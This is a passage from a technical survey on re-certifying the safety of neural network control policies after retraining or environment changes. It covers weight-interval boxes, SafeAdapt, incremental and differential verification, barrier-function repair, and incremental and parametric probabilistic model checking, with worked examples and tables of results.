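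For example, suppose a network has one input, equal to 2, and one hidden unit that multiplies it by a weight of 1. The safe action's score is the hidden value times 1, and the unsafe action's score is the hidden value times 0.5. If every weight may move up or down by as much as 0.1, the hidden value lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The safe score is then at least 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, and the unsafe score is at most 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32. Every network with weights in these ranges therefore scores the safe action higher for this input.

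If the weights may move by 0.2, the same calculation gives a safe score of at least 1.28 and an unsafe score of at most 1.68, so it fails to certify this larger box. Yet every network in the box still gives the safe action the higher score, because both scores use the same hidden value and the safe action's weight (at least 0.8) is always larger than the unsafe action's (at most 0.7). The calculation misses this because it uses the lowest hidden value for the safe score and the highest for the unsafe score.

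An interval calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. But the errors from ignoring dependencies between values add up, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider. Uncertainty in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the method tends to give early weights very narrow intervals. In a deep network, the early layers may effectively freeze.

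A box that contains only the current weights is valid but useless, so the next step is to look for a large one. Let a be the list of interval widths, worst(a) the highest error rate that the interval bounds allow within the box, and δ the highest acceptable error rate. The search looks for a saddle point of

size(a) + λ × (δ − worst(a)),

where λ ≥ 0 is a price for breaking the limit. It alternates between two steps. One adjusts the widths to increase the whole expression. The other raises λ if the worst error exceeds δ and lowers it if there is room to spare. When λ is high, the first step narrows the intervals that do the most harm. This is called a primal-dual search, and it usually finds a good box, not the best one.

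The search needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights. An error rate does not, so the search uses a smooth substitute. A separate calculation then checks the finished box against the true measure, so a poor search can produce a small box or none, but not a false certificate.

A larger box is not always better for learning a second task. In one of the paper's experiments, the best boxes appeared early in the search, long before the largest ones. The search then widened the intervals of weights that hardly mattered, while the intervals of important weights stayed narrow. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search and chooses among them later.

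To keep the weights inside the box, the training procedure moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint after each step. If several tasks need protection, each gets its own box, and the weights must stay in the intersection of all of them. This intersection can only shrink as tasks are added, so every protected task leaves less room for the next.

If the specification is an average over a distribution of inputs, such as accuracy, the certificate also needs a correction for sampling. Hoeffding's inequality gives a correction of 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. A single correction covers every network in the box, because it applies to the worst case over the box for each sample. The samples must be independent of the box, so they should not be the ones used to construct it.

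Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, not policies. Learning two tasks from a set of handwritten digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The search for the box took 13 of the 43 seconds. Accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods that offer no guarantee. In the experiments with large language models, however, only a single layer on top of the frozen model could change, which avoids the problem of depth.

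### SafeAdapt: from classifiers to policies

Updating a policy changes the states it visits and therefore the data it is tested on, whereas a classifier's test data stay the same when its weights change. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring safe behaviour in every state where a mistake is possible, whether or not the policy ever visits it.

The SafeAdapt method starts with a rule that labels an action in a state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. Engineers can often write such a rule without knowing the transition probabilities, for instance "next to a hole, moving towards the hole is unsafe". States with at least one unsafe action are called safety-critical. The old policy, trained on the "source task", must choose a safe action in every safety-critical state, and SafeAdapt is meant to keep this true while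 the policy learns a new task.

SafeAdapt assumes that the policy is greedy, so it always takes its most probable action. As the weights change, the policy can switch abruptly between safe and unsafe actions, but the search for a box needs a measure that changes more smoothly. SafeAdapt therefore uses a soft score, the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions.

If a state has k safe actions and the score is above k/(1+k), the greedy action, meaning the most probable one, must be safe. For example, when k = 3 the threshold is 0.75. If three safe actions share more than 0.75 of the probability, at least one of them has more than 0.25. The unsafe actions share less than 0.25, so none of them can be the most probable.

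A lower score does not determine whether the greedy action is safe. If three safe actions have probabilities 0.40, 0.15 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.30, the score is 0.70 and the greedy action is safe. If the safe actions instead have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the score is still 0.70, but the greedy action is the unsafe one.

SafeAdapt requires the score to exceed the threshold in every safety-critical state and for every weight setting in the box. It uses one threshold for all states, set by the state with the most safe actions. A state with one safe action may therefore need a score of 0.75 when 0.5 would be enough, which makes the box smaller than necessary. SafeAdapt then trains on the new task with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and at the end of each update moves any weights outside the box back into it.

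Anisimov and colleagues compared this with unconstrained PPO and with elastic weight consolidation, a standard method for reducing forgetting that penalizes changes to weights that mattered to the old task. A large enough reward on the new task can outweigh that penalty.

The main test was Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The new task moved the holes. These are the averages over ten training runs on a 4×4 grid:

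| After training on the new task | SafeAdapt | Elastic weight consolidation | Unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task: share of critical states with a safe action | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Old task: share of safe runs | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Old task: reward (maximum 1) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| New task: reward (maximum 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A policy can choose correctly in 94% of critical states and still fail on 40% of its runs, because one bad choice on its usual route is enough to make a run fail. All three methods mastered the new task, so on this grid the guarantee did not reduce performance on that task.

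In Poisoned Apple, a 5×5 grid where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the difference was smaller. SafeAdapt again chose safely in every critical state, compared with 93% for the other two methods, but all three produced only safe runs on the old task. The other two methods' unsafe choices were in states that their policies didn't reach. SafeAdapt didn't preserve the agent's skill at collecting good apples. Its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unconstrained training.

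On a second series of Frozen Lake grids, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record at 4×4, 6×6 and 8×8, while unconstrained training left only about half of the critical states safe. SafeAdapt first fell behind on the new task at 8×8, where it succeeded 88% of the time and the other methods always succeeded. (The paper gives ten runs, but if each run either succeeds or fails, 88% and the reported spread fit seven successes out of eight better than any result out of ten.) The largest grid has 64 cells, so the experiments provide little evidence about realistic state spaces.

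### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the old task in the old environment. In Frozen Lake, the updated agent would still avoid the old holes if someone put it back on the old grid, but it could fall into the new holes during training or afterwards. A team that retrains a robot because its surroundings have changed usually cares most about the new surroundings, where SafeAdapt provides no guarantee unless the unsafe actions are the same in both environments.

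The labels that mark actions as safe or unsafe depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If a worn floor makes a known slip more likely, the same actions remain unsafe and the certificate still holds. But if the wear makes a slip possible where none was before, the labels are wrong and the proof no longer applies.

The drawback of this tolerance is that the rule allows no risk. The 100-step robot has a small chance of becoming unsafe whatever it does, so each of its actions would count as unsafe. SafeAdapt requires at least one safe action in every critical state, so it could not certify this robot, even though the robot meets a requirement of 0.95.

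Where the method applies, it proves one property, "always safe" with no deadline. An agent that starts in a safe state and never takes an action that could lead directly to an unsafe one stays safe forever, with probability 1. But the labels cover only one step ahead and can't express "eventually at the dock" or "carrying until at the dock", so a robot that never moves might satisfy the certificate. For future work, Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a safety analysis that covers several steps ahead.

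Two other conditions are easy to break in practice. First, the proof requires a finite list of states so that the score can be checked in every critical one. A robot with continuous position and speed has no such list unless someone divides its state space into cells. Second, the policy must be greedy when deployed. If it sampled its actions instead, a score of 0.76 would leave a 24% chance of an unsafe action in each critical state, and the chance of choosing safely in 100 such states in a row would be about one in a trillion.

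The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task. If both tasks give the network the same input but need different actions, no policy can serve both. The Frozen Lake network avoids this conflict because its input includes a label identifying the task. But with such a label, it is simpler to keep the old network for the old task and train a separate one for the new task. That preserves the old certificate in full and puts no limit on training, though it requires storing two networks. The box is more useful when no task label is available, as in Poisoned Apple, or when one policy has to keep improving at the same task.

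### Repairing the network after training

A third approach lets training go further and repairs the network if a property breaks. Pham and Sun (2024) take this approach in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, where "regression" has its software engineering meaning of losing behaviour that used to work. They test classifiers. For each verified property, they keep the interval the verifier found for every neuron, and these intervals together form the proof.

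Their method generates a few inputs to which the property applies, labels them with the old network's outputs, and adds them to the new training data. During training, it also penalises neuron values that leave their intervals on relevant inputs. If the stored proof no longer works, the method tries to verify the property from scratch. If that fails too, it may widen the intervals as far as the property allows, and then it shifts the neurons' biases (the constants added to their inputs) to bring their values back into the intervals.

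Pham and Sun started with 102 verified properties and kept all of them:

| Networks | Verified properties | Kept by plain retraining | Kept by Pham and Sun's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 42 | 37 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Small photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Income prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The simplest step, adding the generated inputs, preserved 101 of the 102 properties alone. Only one network needed its biases shifted, which reduced its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. However, the method may fail to restore some certificates. It drops these, and the theorem covers only the certificates that survive the repair.

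A network can keep its certified properties and still become inaccurate. In a further experiment, Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, verified 25 properties, and then retrained it four times, on two new digits each time. All 25 properties still held, but overall accuracy fell to 34%, and accuracy on the digits 2 to 7, which had no certificates, fell to 0%. The collision-avoidance networks are the closest to policies because they choose steering advice, but even their properties concern single decisions, not whole flights.

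### Before, after or during use

The best argument for guaranteeing updates in advance is that, with a box, one calculation covers every intermediate version of the policy. A robot that learns on the job may change its weights thousands of times a day, and nobody can run a full verification after each change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also point to medical devices, where guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration allows manufacturers to plan updates in advance if they can show that the updates will be safe.

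If updates are rare, checking afterwards is often better. The check covers one network instead of every network in a box, so it can be much less conservative, as SPoRt's 1,000 test runs showed. It also doesn't limit what the policy can learn. But the new policy may fail the check after the team has paid to train it, and any learning in the real environment before the check happens without a guarantee.

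The remaining option is a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. A certificate covers the closed-loop system, so if that system includes the shield, it doesn't matter for safety which component prevents an accident. Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield can hide when the policy no longer behaves safely on its own. That is a real concern if the shield might fail or someone might remove it.

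A shield could also replace SafeAdapt's restrictions on training, because SafeAdapt already has a list of the unsafe actions in every critical state. A robot that carried this list and took its highest-scoring safe action would have the same guarantee on the old task, with no limit on training. SafeAdapt is preferable if the robot can't evaluate the labelling rule while it runs, perhaps because the rule needs a map or sensor that is available only in the laboratory.

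A team can also combine these options. It can let the policy learn freely inside a box and run a full check when training keeps reaching the edges. If the policy passes, the team computes a new box around the policy's current weights, which restores some room to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do something similar in a version of their method that stores old data, and it improved accuracy considerably on the harder handwritten-digit tests. How often a team can move the box depends on how much computation the full check takes.

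## How much of an old proof can be reused when the policy network changes?

A full check of an updated network can reuse part of the old proof. Much of the work in verification is dividing the problem into cases easy enough to prove, and a division that worked for the old weights often works for slightly different ones. Another option is to prove that the new network's outputs stay close to the old network's. Both methods deal with single decisions, so extending their results to whole runs takes a further argument.

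### Proof by cases

Verifiers usually prove properties such as "for every input in this region, the output is at most 1.2". According to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), most verifiers that always reach a definite answer use branch and bound.

For example, suppose a network receives a robot's sideways distance x from the middle of a corridor, between −1 and 1 metres, and computes a speed. It has two hidden units. One multiplies x by 1 and the other multiplies x by −1. Each unit replaces a negative result with 0 (ReLU), and the network outputs the sum of the two. Interval bounds, as in the previous section, put each unit between 0 and 1, so they show only that the output is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive at the same time.

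Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0, and if x is negative, the first unit gives 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the limit of 1.2 holds for every input. The verifier records its splits in a tree, with the original problem at the root and the cases it proved at the leaves.

Real verifiers use tighter bounds than intervals. They also split the problem into cases, by the range of an input or by the sign of a ReLU's input. When a bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier also gets a candidate counterexample, which it runs through the network. If the output breaks the limit, the property is false and the search stops. Otherwise the verifier splits again. Once it has fixed the sign at every ReLU, the network is linear and the bound is exact. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, about 10⁹⁰, so the verifier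 needs splits that settle the question long before it has checked them all.

### Keeping the cases for a new network

Suppose retraining changes the weights on the two hidden units from 1 and 1 to 1.1 and 0.9. A verifier that starts again computes a bound of 2 for the whole problem, splits it into two cases, and computes bounds of 1.1 and 0.9 for them. A verifier that keeps the old tree starts with the two cases.

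IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, reuses only the old proof's tree of case splits. It recomputes the bound at every leaf with the new weights and splits any leaf where the bound is no longer good enough. The cases cover every input whatever the weights are, so an unsuitable tree can waste time but can't lead to a false certificate. The new network must have the same architecture so that each split still refers to an existing ReLU.

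A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so starting at the leaves saves just under half of the bound calculations if the new network needs the same splits. To save more, IVAN prunes the tree. It scores each old split by how much it tightened the bound in the worse of its two branches. If the score is low, IVAN replaces the split with one of its branches and discards the other. The splits in the remaining branch then apply to the whole region that the removed split had divided, so no part of it goes unchecked. The scores also guide any new splits. In the paper's small example, verifying the updated network takes nine bound calculations from scratch, five from the old leaves and three from the pruned tree.

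Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network faster. They also changed every weight at random by up to a fixed percentage. The speed-ups compare IVAN with the same kind of verifier starting from scratch, so a value below 1 means that IVAN was slower:

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random, 2% | Random, 10% |
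|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

The gains come mostly from hard problems. In the best single case, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On easy problems, IVAN is slightly slower because it has to store and process the tree.

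Rounding changes weights very little, and the benefit of reusing the old tree shrinks as the changes grow. At 10%, four of the five networks took longer to verify with the old tree than without it. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% test changes a network more than rounding or fine-tuning usually does, but they didn't test a policy that had continued training. A team that doesn't know how much its policy has changed could run both verifiers in parallel and stop when either finishes, which at worst doubles the computation.

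Sometimes the old proof covers the new network without any new bounds, as Ugare and colleagues prove for small changes to the last layer. In the corridor example, the old bound was 1.0 and the limit 1.2, leaving a margin of 0.2. The vector of hidden values has length at most 1, so a change of length d in the output weights moves the output by at most d. The retraining above changed these weights by 0.1 and −0.1, a vector of length 0.14, which is within the margin, so the limit still holds. The old proof therefore also gives a small certified region of weights, though only for the last layer.

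Other methods differ in what they carry over. FANC, an earlier tool from Ugare's group, transfers bounds to several approximations of a network. According to Ugare and colleagues, it works only for certain changes to images, such as rotations or altered patches, and may fail to reach an answer. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) first looks for a new counterexample in the case where the old network broke the property.

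*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to the whole tree. Its tool, Olive, ranks the old cases by depth and by how close each came to failing, and starts with those most likely to contain a counterexample. In tests on 1,445 problems from 15 pruned or rounded networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when the property was false and about as fast when it was true. This suits re-certification, where a team wants to reject a bad update quickly, but proving that an update is good still requires covering every case.

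### Reusing results on the same network

A verifier can reuse more if the network stays the same and only the question changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that stores conflicts, combinations of ReLU signs that it has shown to contain no violation. For example, if a combination contains no violation for inputs between −1 and 1, it contains none for inputs between 0 and 1. The verifier can therefore skip that combination in every narrower question without recomputing a bound.

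This doesn't carry over to a retrained network because a conflict depends on the weights, and new weights may allow a violation where the old ones did not. IVAN avoids this problem by proving every case again.

Reusing conflicts can still speed up work within each round of re-certification. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 491 hard queries from the training of a certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Their verifier splits a query's input region when it runs out of time, and each part inherits the conflicts found so far. This reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The speed-up was a factor of only 1.35 on a different task, finding how far an image can change before a digit classifier labels it differently.

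### Bounding the difference between old and new outputs

Suppose a verifier has proved that the old network's output is at most 0.8 over some region, and the property allows at most 1.0. If the new output differs from the old one by at most 0.15 for every input in the region, it is at most 0.95 and the property still holds. If the best available bound on the difference is 0.25, the new output is only guaranteed to be at most 1.05. The property may still hold, because the largest difference may occur where the old output was low, or the bound may be loose. The verifier can then split the region and try again, or check the new network directly.

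Bounding each network separately gives a poor estimate of the difference. Say the input x lies between 0 and 2. The old network multiplies it by 1, applies ReLU and multiplies by 0.4, while the new one uses 1.02 and 0.41. The old output lies between 0 and 0.8 and the new one between 0 and 0.8364, so these ranges alone allow a difference of 0.8364. Differential verification, which a tool called ReluDiff introduced in 2020, instead follows the difference through the layers. With old and new hidden values h and h′ and old and new weights w and w′,

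w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

Here the hidden values differ by at most 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, and ReLU can't increase that. The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.41 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.0364, so the new output is at most 0.8364. Checking the new network directly would be just as easy in this small example, but the difference bound is more useful when the old proof took a lot of computation or there are many properties to renew. The single bound of 0.0364 renews every upper limit on this output that the old proofs established with at least that much margin, whereas IVAN has to work through a separate tree for each limit.

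*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes, sets that track how values depend on the inputs, to bound the difference between two networks. This avoids some of the looseness of intervals. The paper's tool, VeryDiff, was faster than other tools at proving that two networks' outputs stay within a given distance of each other, with a median speed-up above 10 in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 in the ninth. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, it was over 300 times as fast as a leading general verifier. These gains depend on the two networks having similar weights.

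*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks that use polynomials instead of the usual activation functions, which allows them to run on encrypted data.

Differential verification works less well for policies that choose from a list of actions, because a small difference in scores can change the choice when two actions are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues found no speed-up for proving that two classifiers always choose the same class, and argue that no differential method can avoid this. They propose a weaker property that roughly requires agreement only where the classifier is confident. For a policy, this property leaves close decisions without a guarantee. A team could instead prove directly that the new action is safe, since it doesn't need to match the old one.

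### From one decision to a whole run

Differential verification compares two networks on the same input. But if a new policy makes a robot act differently at the first step, the robot is in a different state at the second, so the new policy receives inputs that the old one wouldn't have.

Let y be the robot's sideways position in a corridor and let the policy choose its sideways speed u, so that after a tenth of a second the position is y + 0.1u. There is no randomness. Suppose a verifier has shown that, at every position, the new policy's speed is within 0.15 metres per second of the old one's. After one step, the old and new robots are at most 0.015 metres apart. What happens next depends on how the old policy reacts to a change in position:

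- If its speed doesn't depend on position, the gap can grow by 0.015 metres per step, to 1.5 metres after 100 steps.
- If it steers back to the middle with u = −y, the existing gap shrinks by 10% at each step before up to 0.015 metres is added, so the gap never exceeds 0.15 metres.
- If we know only that its speed changes by at most 1 metre per second for each metre of displacement, we must allow the gap to grow by 10% per step. After 100 steps the bound is over 2 kilometres, which is useless.

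The same bound on single decisions can therefore support very different claims about a whole run. Measuring how strongly one network reacts to changes in its input is a separate verification problem. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses it by tracking the differences between two executions of the same network.

One way to renew the guarantee is to rebuild the reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in after each number of steps. If an action changes in one of the states reachable after ten steps, every set from step eleven onwards may be wrong. An invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, is often easier to renew. With u = −y, the old robot never leaves the strip within 1 metre of the middle, since from the edge it moves to 0.9. The new robot moves to at most 0.915, so the same strip is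 an invariant for the new policy too. If the walls are further away than that, a robot that starts in the strip stays safe forever, and proving this only requires checking one decision from each position.

A barrier function proves safety in a similar way. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) list three conditions for one in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*. The function must be at least 0 in every starting state and below 0 in every unsafe state, and its rate of change under the policy must keep it from falling below 0. Only the third condition (the step condition) depends on the policy, so the other two still hold after any retraining. The same is true of the supermartingale certificates described earlier. Incremental verifiers can help recheck step conditions. If the check fails, the new policy may still be safe, but proving that may require a new function or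 invariant.

In a random environment, a team would first have to turn the bound on actions into a bound on next-state distributions, and could then use the coupling bound.

### Repairing a controller from observed violations

Rechecking the step condition everywhere requires a model of the environment. Yu and colleagues consider deterministic systems that the developers can run but can't describe with equations. They use a two-component loop to improve both a policy network and a barrier function, which is also a neural network.

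During runs, the monitor flags states where the system is unsafe or the barrier function breaks one of its conditions. It estimates the rate of change from successive observations. The learner then retrains both networks on the flagged states, with a penalty for each broken condition. A predictive version of the monitor estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state or break a condition, and can flag states before either happens. Monitoring and retraining repeat until the monitor finds no more violations.

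The main test was a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. After monitoring 1,000 runs and retraining, Yu and colleagues measured the results on 50 further runs:

| Retraining data | Flagged states | Time spent safe | Time step condition held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Unsafe states and broken conditions | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
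| Predictive monitor, fewest flags | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |
| Predictive monitor, most flags | 1,000 | 99.09% | 91.67% |

Monitoring the barrier function helped. The choice of states to flag mattered more than their number, since the predictive monitor achieved more with 146 flagged states than the simplest monitor did with 878.

However, this repair does not preserve any guarantee. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a repaired policy could in principle be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. The repaired barrier function isn't a proof either, since its step condition still failed about 9% of the time. The monitor checked only the states the drone visited, so even finding no violations would not have been a proof.

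The safety rates also measure the share of time spent safe, not the share of runs that stayed safe throughout. With 1,200 observations per run, being unsafe 0.87% of the time means about ten unsafe observations per run on average. These could come from a few bad runs or from brief violations in every run. If every run had a violation, the probability of satisfying "always safe" would be close to 0. A new statistical certificate would need fresh runs of the repaired policy with its weights frozen. Fifty runs without a violation would support a satisfaction probability of at least about 0.94 at 95% confidence.

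Repairing only the barrier function and keeping the policy fixed is safer. Yu and colleagues did this for a simulated ship whose policy was already safe almost all the time, and the number of broken conditions fell. Such a repair doesn't change the closed-loop system, so any certificate that the ship's policy had from sampled runs would remain valid.

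## How is a satisfaction probability recomputed when the environment model changes?

If the environment changes and the policy stays the same, proofs about the policy network's individual decisions still hold. Some or all of the calculation on the environment model has to be redone, depending on what changed. New probabilities on existing transitions are fairly easy to handle, but new transitions are harder.

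### A loop of measuring and checking

Suppose a robot has to get through a heavy door. Each attempt opens the door with probability p, makes the robot fall with probability f, and otherwise changes nothing, so the robot tries again. Let x be the probability that it gets through without falling. Then

x = p + (1 − p − f) · x, so x = p/(p + f).

With p = 0.6 and f = 0.02, x is 0.968. If the hinge rusts and p drops to 0.3, x drops to 0.938, below a requirement of 0.95. x drops because the robot now makes 3.1 attempts on average instead of 1.6, each with the same 0.02 chance of a fall.

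In runtime quantitative verification, the system catches such changes by repeatedly counting how its attempts end, estimating p and f from the counts, updating the model and recomputing x. If x is too low, the system adapts, for instance by taking another route. Each count is for one action in one state, so it remains useful under a new policy that takes the same action in that state.

Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that self-adaptive systems need this kind of evidence throughout their lifetimes. They require each update to the evidence to finish before the system does anything the old evidence doesn't cover. They also point out that a model checker used in operation needs to be certified itself.

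The loop depends on accurate estimates, and rare events are hard to estimate. Suppose the robot has made 100 attempts on the rusty door and 30 of them succeeded. The expected number of falls is about two, but there is a 40% chance of at most one. With one fall, the estimate of x is 30/31, or 0.968, and with none it is 1. So about 40% of the time, the loop would approve a door that fails the requirement.

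### Recomputing only the affected parts

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the system needs the new result quickly enough to act on it. Checking a large model can take minutes, but a small change, such as one rusty hinge, leaves most of the model unchanged. *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu, 2011) uses this to avoid repeating work.

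One approach divides the model into strongly connected components. A component is a largest possible group of states in which the system can get from any state to any other. Once a run leaves a component it can't return, so the components can be solved one at a time, working backward from those where runs end.

Suppose the robot must pass three doors like the first one and never turns back. Its probability of completing the route is 0.968 from the third door, 0.937 from the second and 0.906 from the first. If the second door's hinge rusts, the value at the third door is still 0.968, because a robot standing there has already passed the rusty one. The values at the second and first doors fall to 0.907 and 0.878. In general, a changed probability affects the stored values in its own component and in every component from which the system can reach it, while all other stored values remain valid.

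The method solves each affected component by repeated rounds, starting from 0 instead of the old values. This takes longer but is better for certificates, because the rounds approach the success probability from below, so stopping early underestimates it. Stopping early after starting from an old value that is now too high would overestimate it.

A further shortcut skips a component if none of its probabilities have changed and the values it depends on have changed by less than a small ε. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu prove that the component's values then also change by less than ε. However, these errors can build up if each update is compared only with the one before. With ε at one in a million, the errors from 1,000 updates could add up to 0.001, which is most of the 0.0012 margin by which the 100-step robot meets its requirement of 0.95. Comparing the new values with those used when the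 component was last solved would prevent this.

The tests changed the probabilities at three randomly chosen states in models of network protocols. The full check in this table also works component by component but reuses nothing:

| Model | States | Full check (seconds) | Incremental check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, largest version | 2,288,771 | 191 | 24.2 |
| Consensus, 2 processes, smaller | 24,678 | 5.3 | 0.03 |
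| Consensus, 2 processes, larger | 32,486 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Consensus, 3 processes | 2,259,817 | 30.9 | 14.0 |
| Wireless network, largest version | 1,295,218 | 16.4 | 0.9 |

The paper describes incremental checking as always faster, and up to 50 times faster in some cases. In its measurements, however, incremental checking was no faster for one version of a protocol and over 100 times faster for another version. The random choice of states probably explains the difference, since a change near the end of the runs affects almost everything before it.

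The savings also depend on the policy. If the robot can go back through any door, the whole building may be a single component, and any change then requires solving all of it again. *Finding the Best Partitioning Policy for Efficient Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Dastranj, Alidoost Nia and Kargahi, 2021) compares policies for a solar-powered sensor network. In one situation, one policy divided the model into 2,224 components and another into 5,004. The paper proposes choosing policies partly for how well they divide the model, but it reports no verification times, so it is unclear how much time this would save.

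### Solving once for a formula

The equation for the door needs solving only once, and the robot can then put any new p and f into p/(p + f). Parametric model checking does the same for larger Markov chains by treating the uncertain probabilities as symbols and computing a formula for the probability that the property holds.

A standard way to get the formula is to eliminate states one by one. To remove a state, the algorithm connects each of its predecessors directly to each of its successors. The new transition's probability is the product of the probabilities of the two transitions it replaces, divided by 1 minus the probability that the removed state returns to itself. At the door, the robot stays put with probability 1 − p − f, so the algorithm divides by p + f.

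A formula can also be rearranged to show which environments are acceptable. For the door, x is at least 0.95 exactly when p is at least 19f, which the robot can check without a model checker. With f = 0.02, p must be at least 0.38, so the hinge can rust quite a lot before the certificate becomes false.

*On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues, describes parametric checking as an alternative to reusing components. It makes most sense when the same few probabilities change often. If any of a million transitions might change, a formula with a symbol for each would be too large to be practical.

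Even small models can produce large formulas. For 20 doors in a row, each with its own p and f, the answer is a product of 20 simple fractions, but multiplying out the denominator gives 2²⁰ terms, over a million. When the robot can return to earlier doors, the answer no longer splits into one fraction per door. Each elimination can then create many new transitions, with longer and longer expressions for their probabilities.

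*Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge* (Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson, 2018) reduces this growth by solving common patterns in models in advance. In one pattern, a system calls a second service if the first fails, so it succeeds with probability p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. The full answer is a short formula over the parts plus a formula for each part, and these are never expanded into a single formula. This was several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools on models of service-based and multi-tier software. The method needs experts to identify the patterns, and each part must have a single entry point, which a software operation usually has but an area of a building may not.

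The formula also assumes a fixed policy, so a robot that can choose between two routes needs a formula for each. Adapting can then take very little computation, because the robot only has to evaluate both formulas and take the better route.

### When transitions appear or vanish

Suppose the rusty door can now also jam permanently, with probability j per attempt. The success probability becomes p/(p + f + j). With p = 0.3 and f = j = 0.02, this is 0.882, but the old formula, which omits j, still gives 0.938. Engineers who foresee the jam can include j from the start and set it to 0, but they can't do this for a hazard nobody has thought of.

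Errors can also occur when a transition's probability falls to zero. For example, if a door has a handrail that makes falls impossible, its formula is p/p, which algebra programs simplify to 1. If somebody then locks the door, p becomes 0 and the robot never gets through, but the simplified formula still gives 1. A system that relies on a formula should therefore check separately that every transition assumed to be possible is still possible.

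The component method of 2011 requires the set of possible transitions to stay the same. Forejt and colleagues later developed ways to build the model itself incrementally, which matters when a network gains devices or a protocol sends more messages. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018) covers chains whose structure changes. State elimination allows some reuse here because it can remove states in any order. A program can eliminate the stable parts of a model first, store the smaller model that remains, and start from there after each reconfiguration.

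### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

For an interval model, the checker computes the property's worst-case probability over the stated ranges. If p lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and f between 0.015 and 0.025, the worst case for the door is 0.55/0.575 = 0.957, which meets the requirement.

This certificate doesn't need renewing while the probabilities stay inside their ranges, even if they change from one attempt to the next. For any values in those ranges, an attempt that ends in either an opening or a fall ends in an opening with probability at least 0.957. The system has to recompute only when it has reason to think that a probability has left its range.

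The ranges usually come from data. Alasmari and colleagues, for instance, put confidence intervals for the parameters into a formula from parametric model checking. A parameter with no observations gets the interval from 0 to 1, so missing data can't make the result look better than it is.

Valid confidence intervals may require a lot of data, though. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 attempts, with observed frequencies of 0.6 for p and 0.02 for f. A 99% interval from Hoeffding's inequality extends 0.051 either side of each estimate, so p may be as low as 0.549 and f as high as 0.071. The worst-case satisfaction probability is then only 0.885. Certifying 0.95 this way takes about 22,000 attempts, during which the robot would fall about 440 times. Tighter intervals such as Clopper–Pearson need less data, but it is clearly better to collect the data in a simulator or with a robot that can fall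 safely.

### Intervals that follow the data

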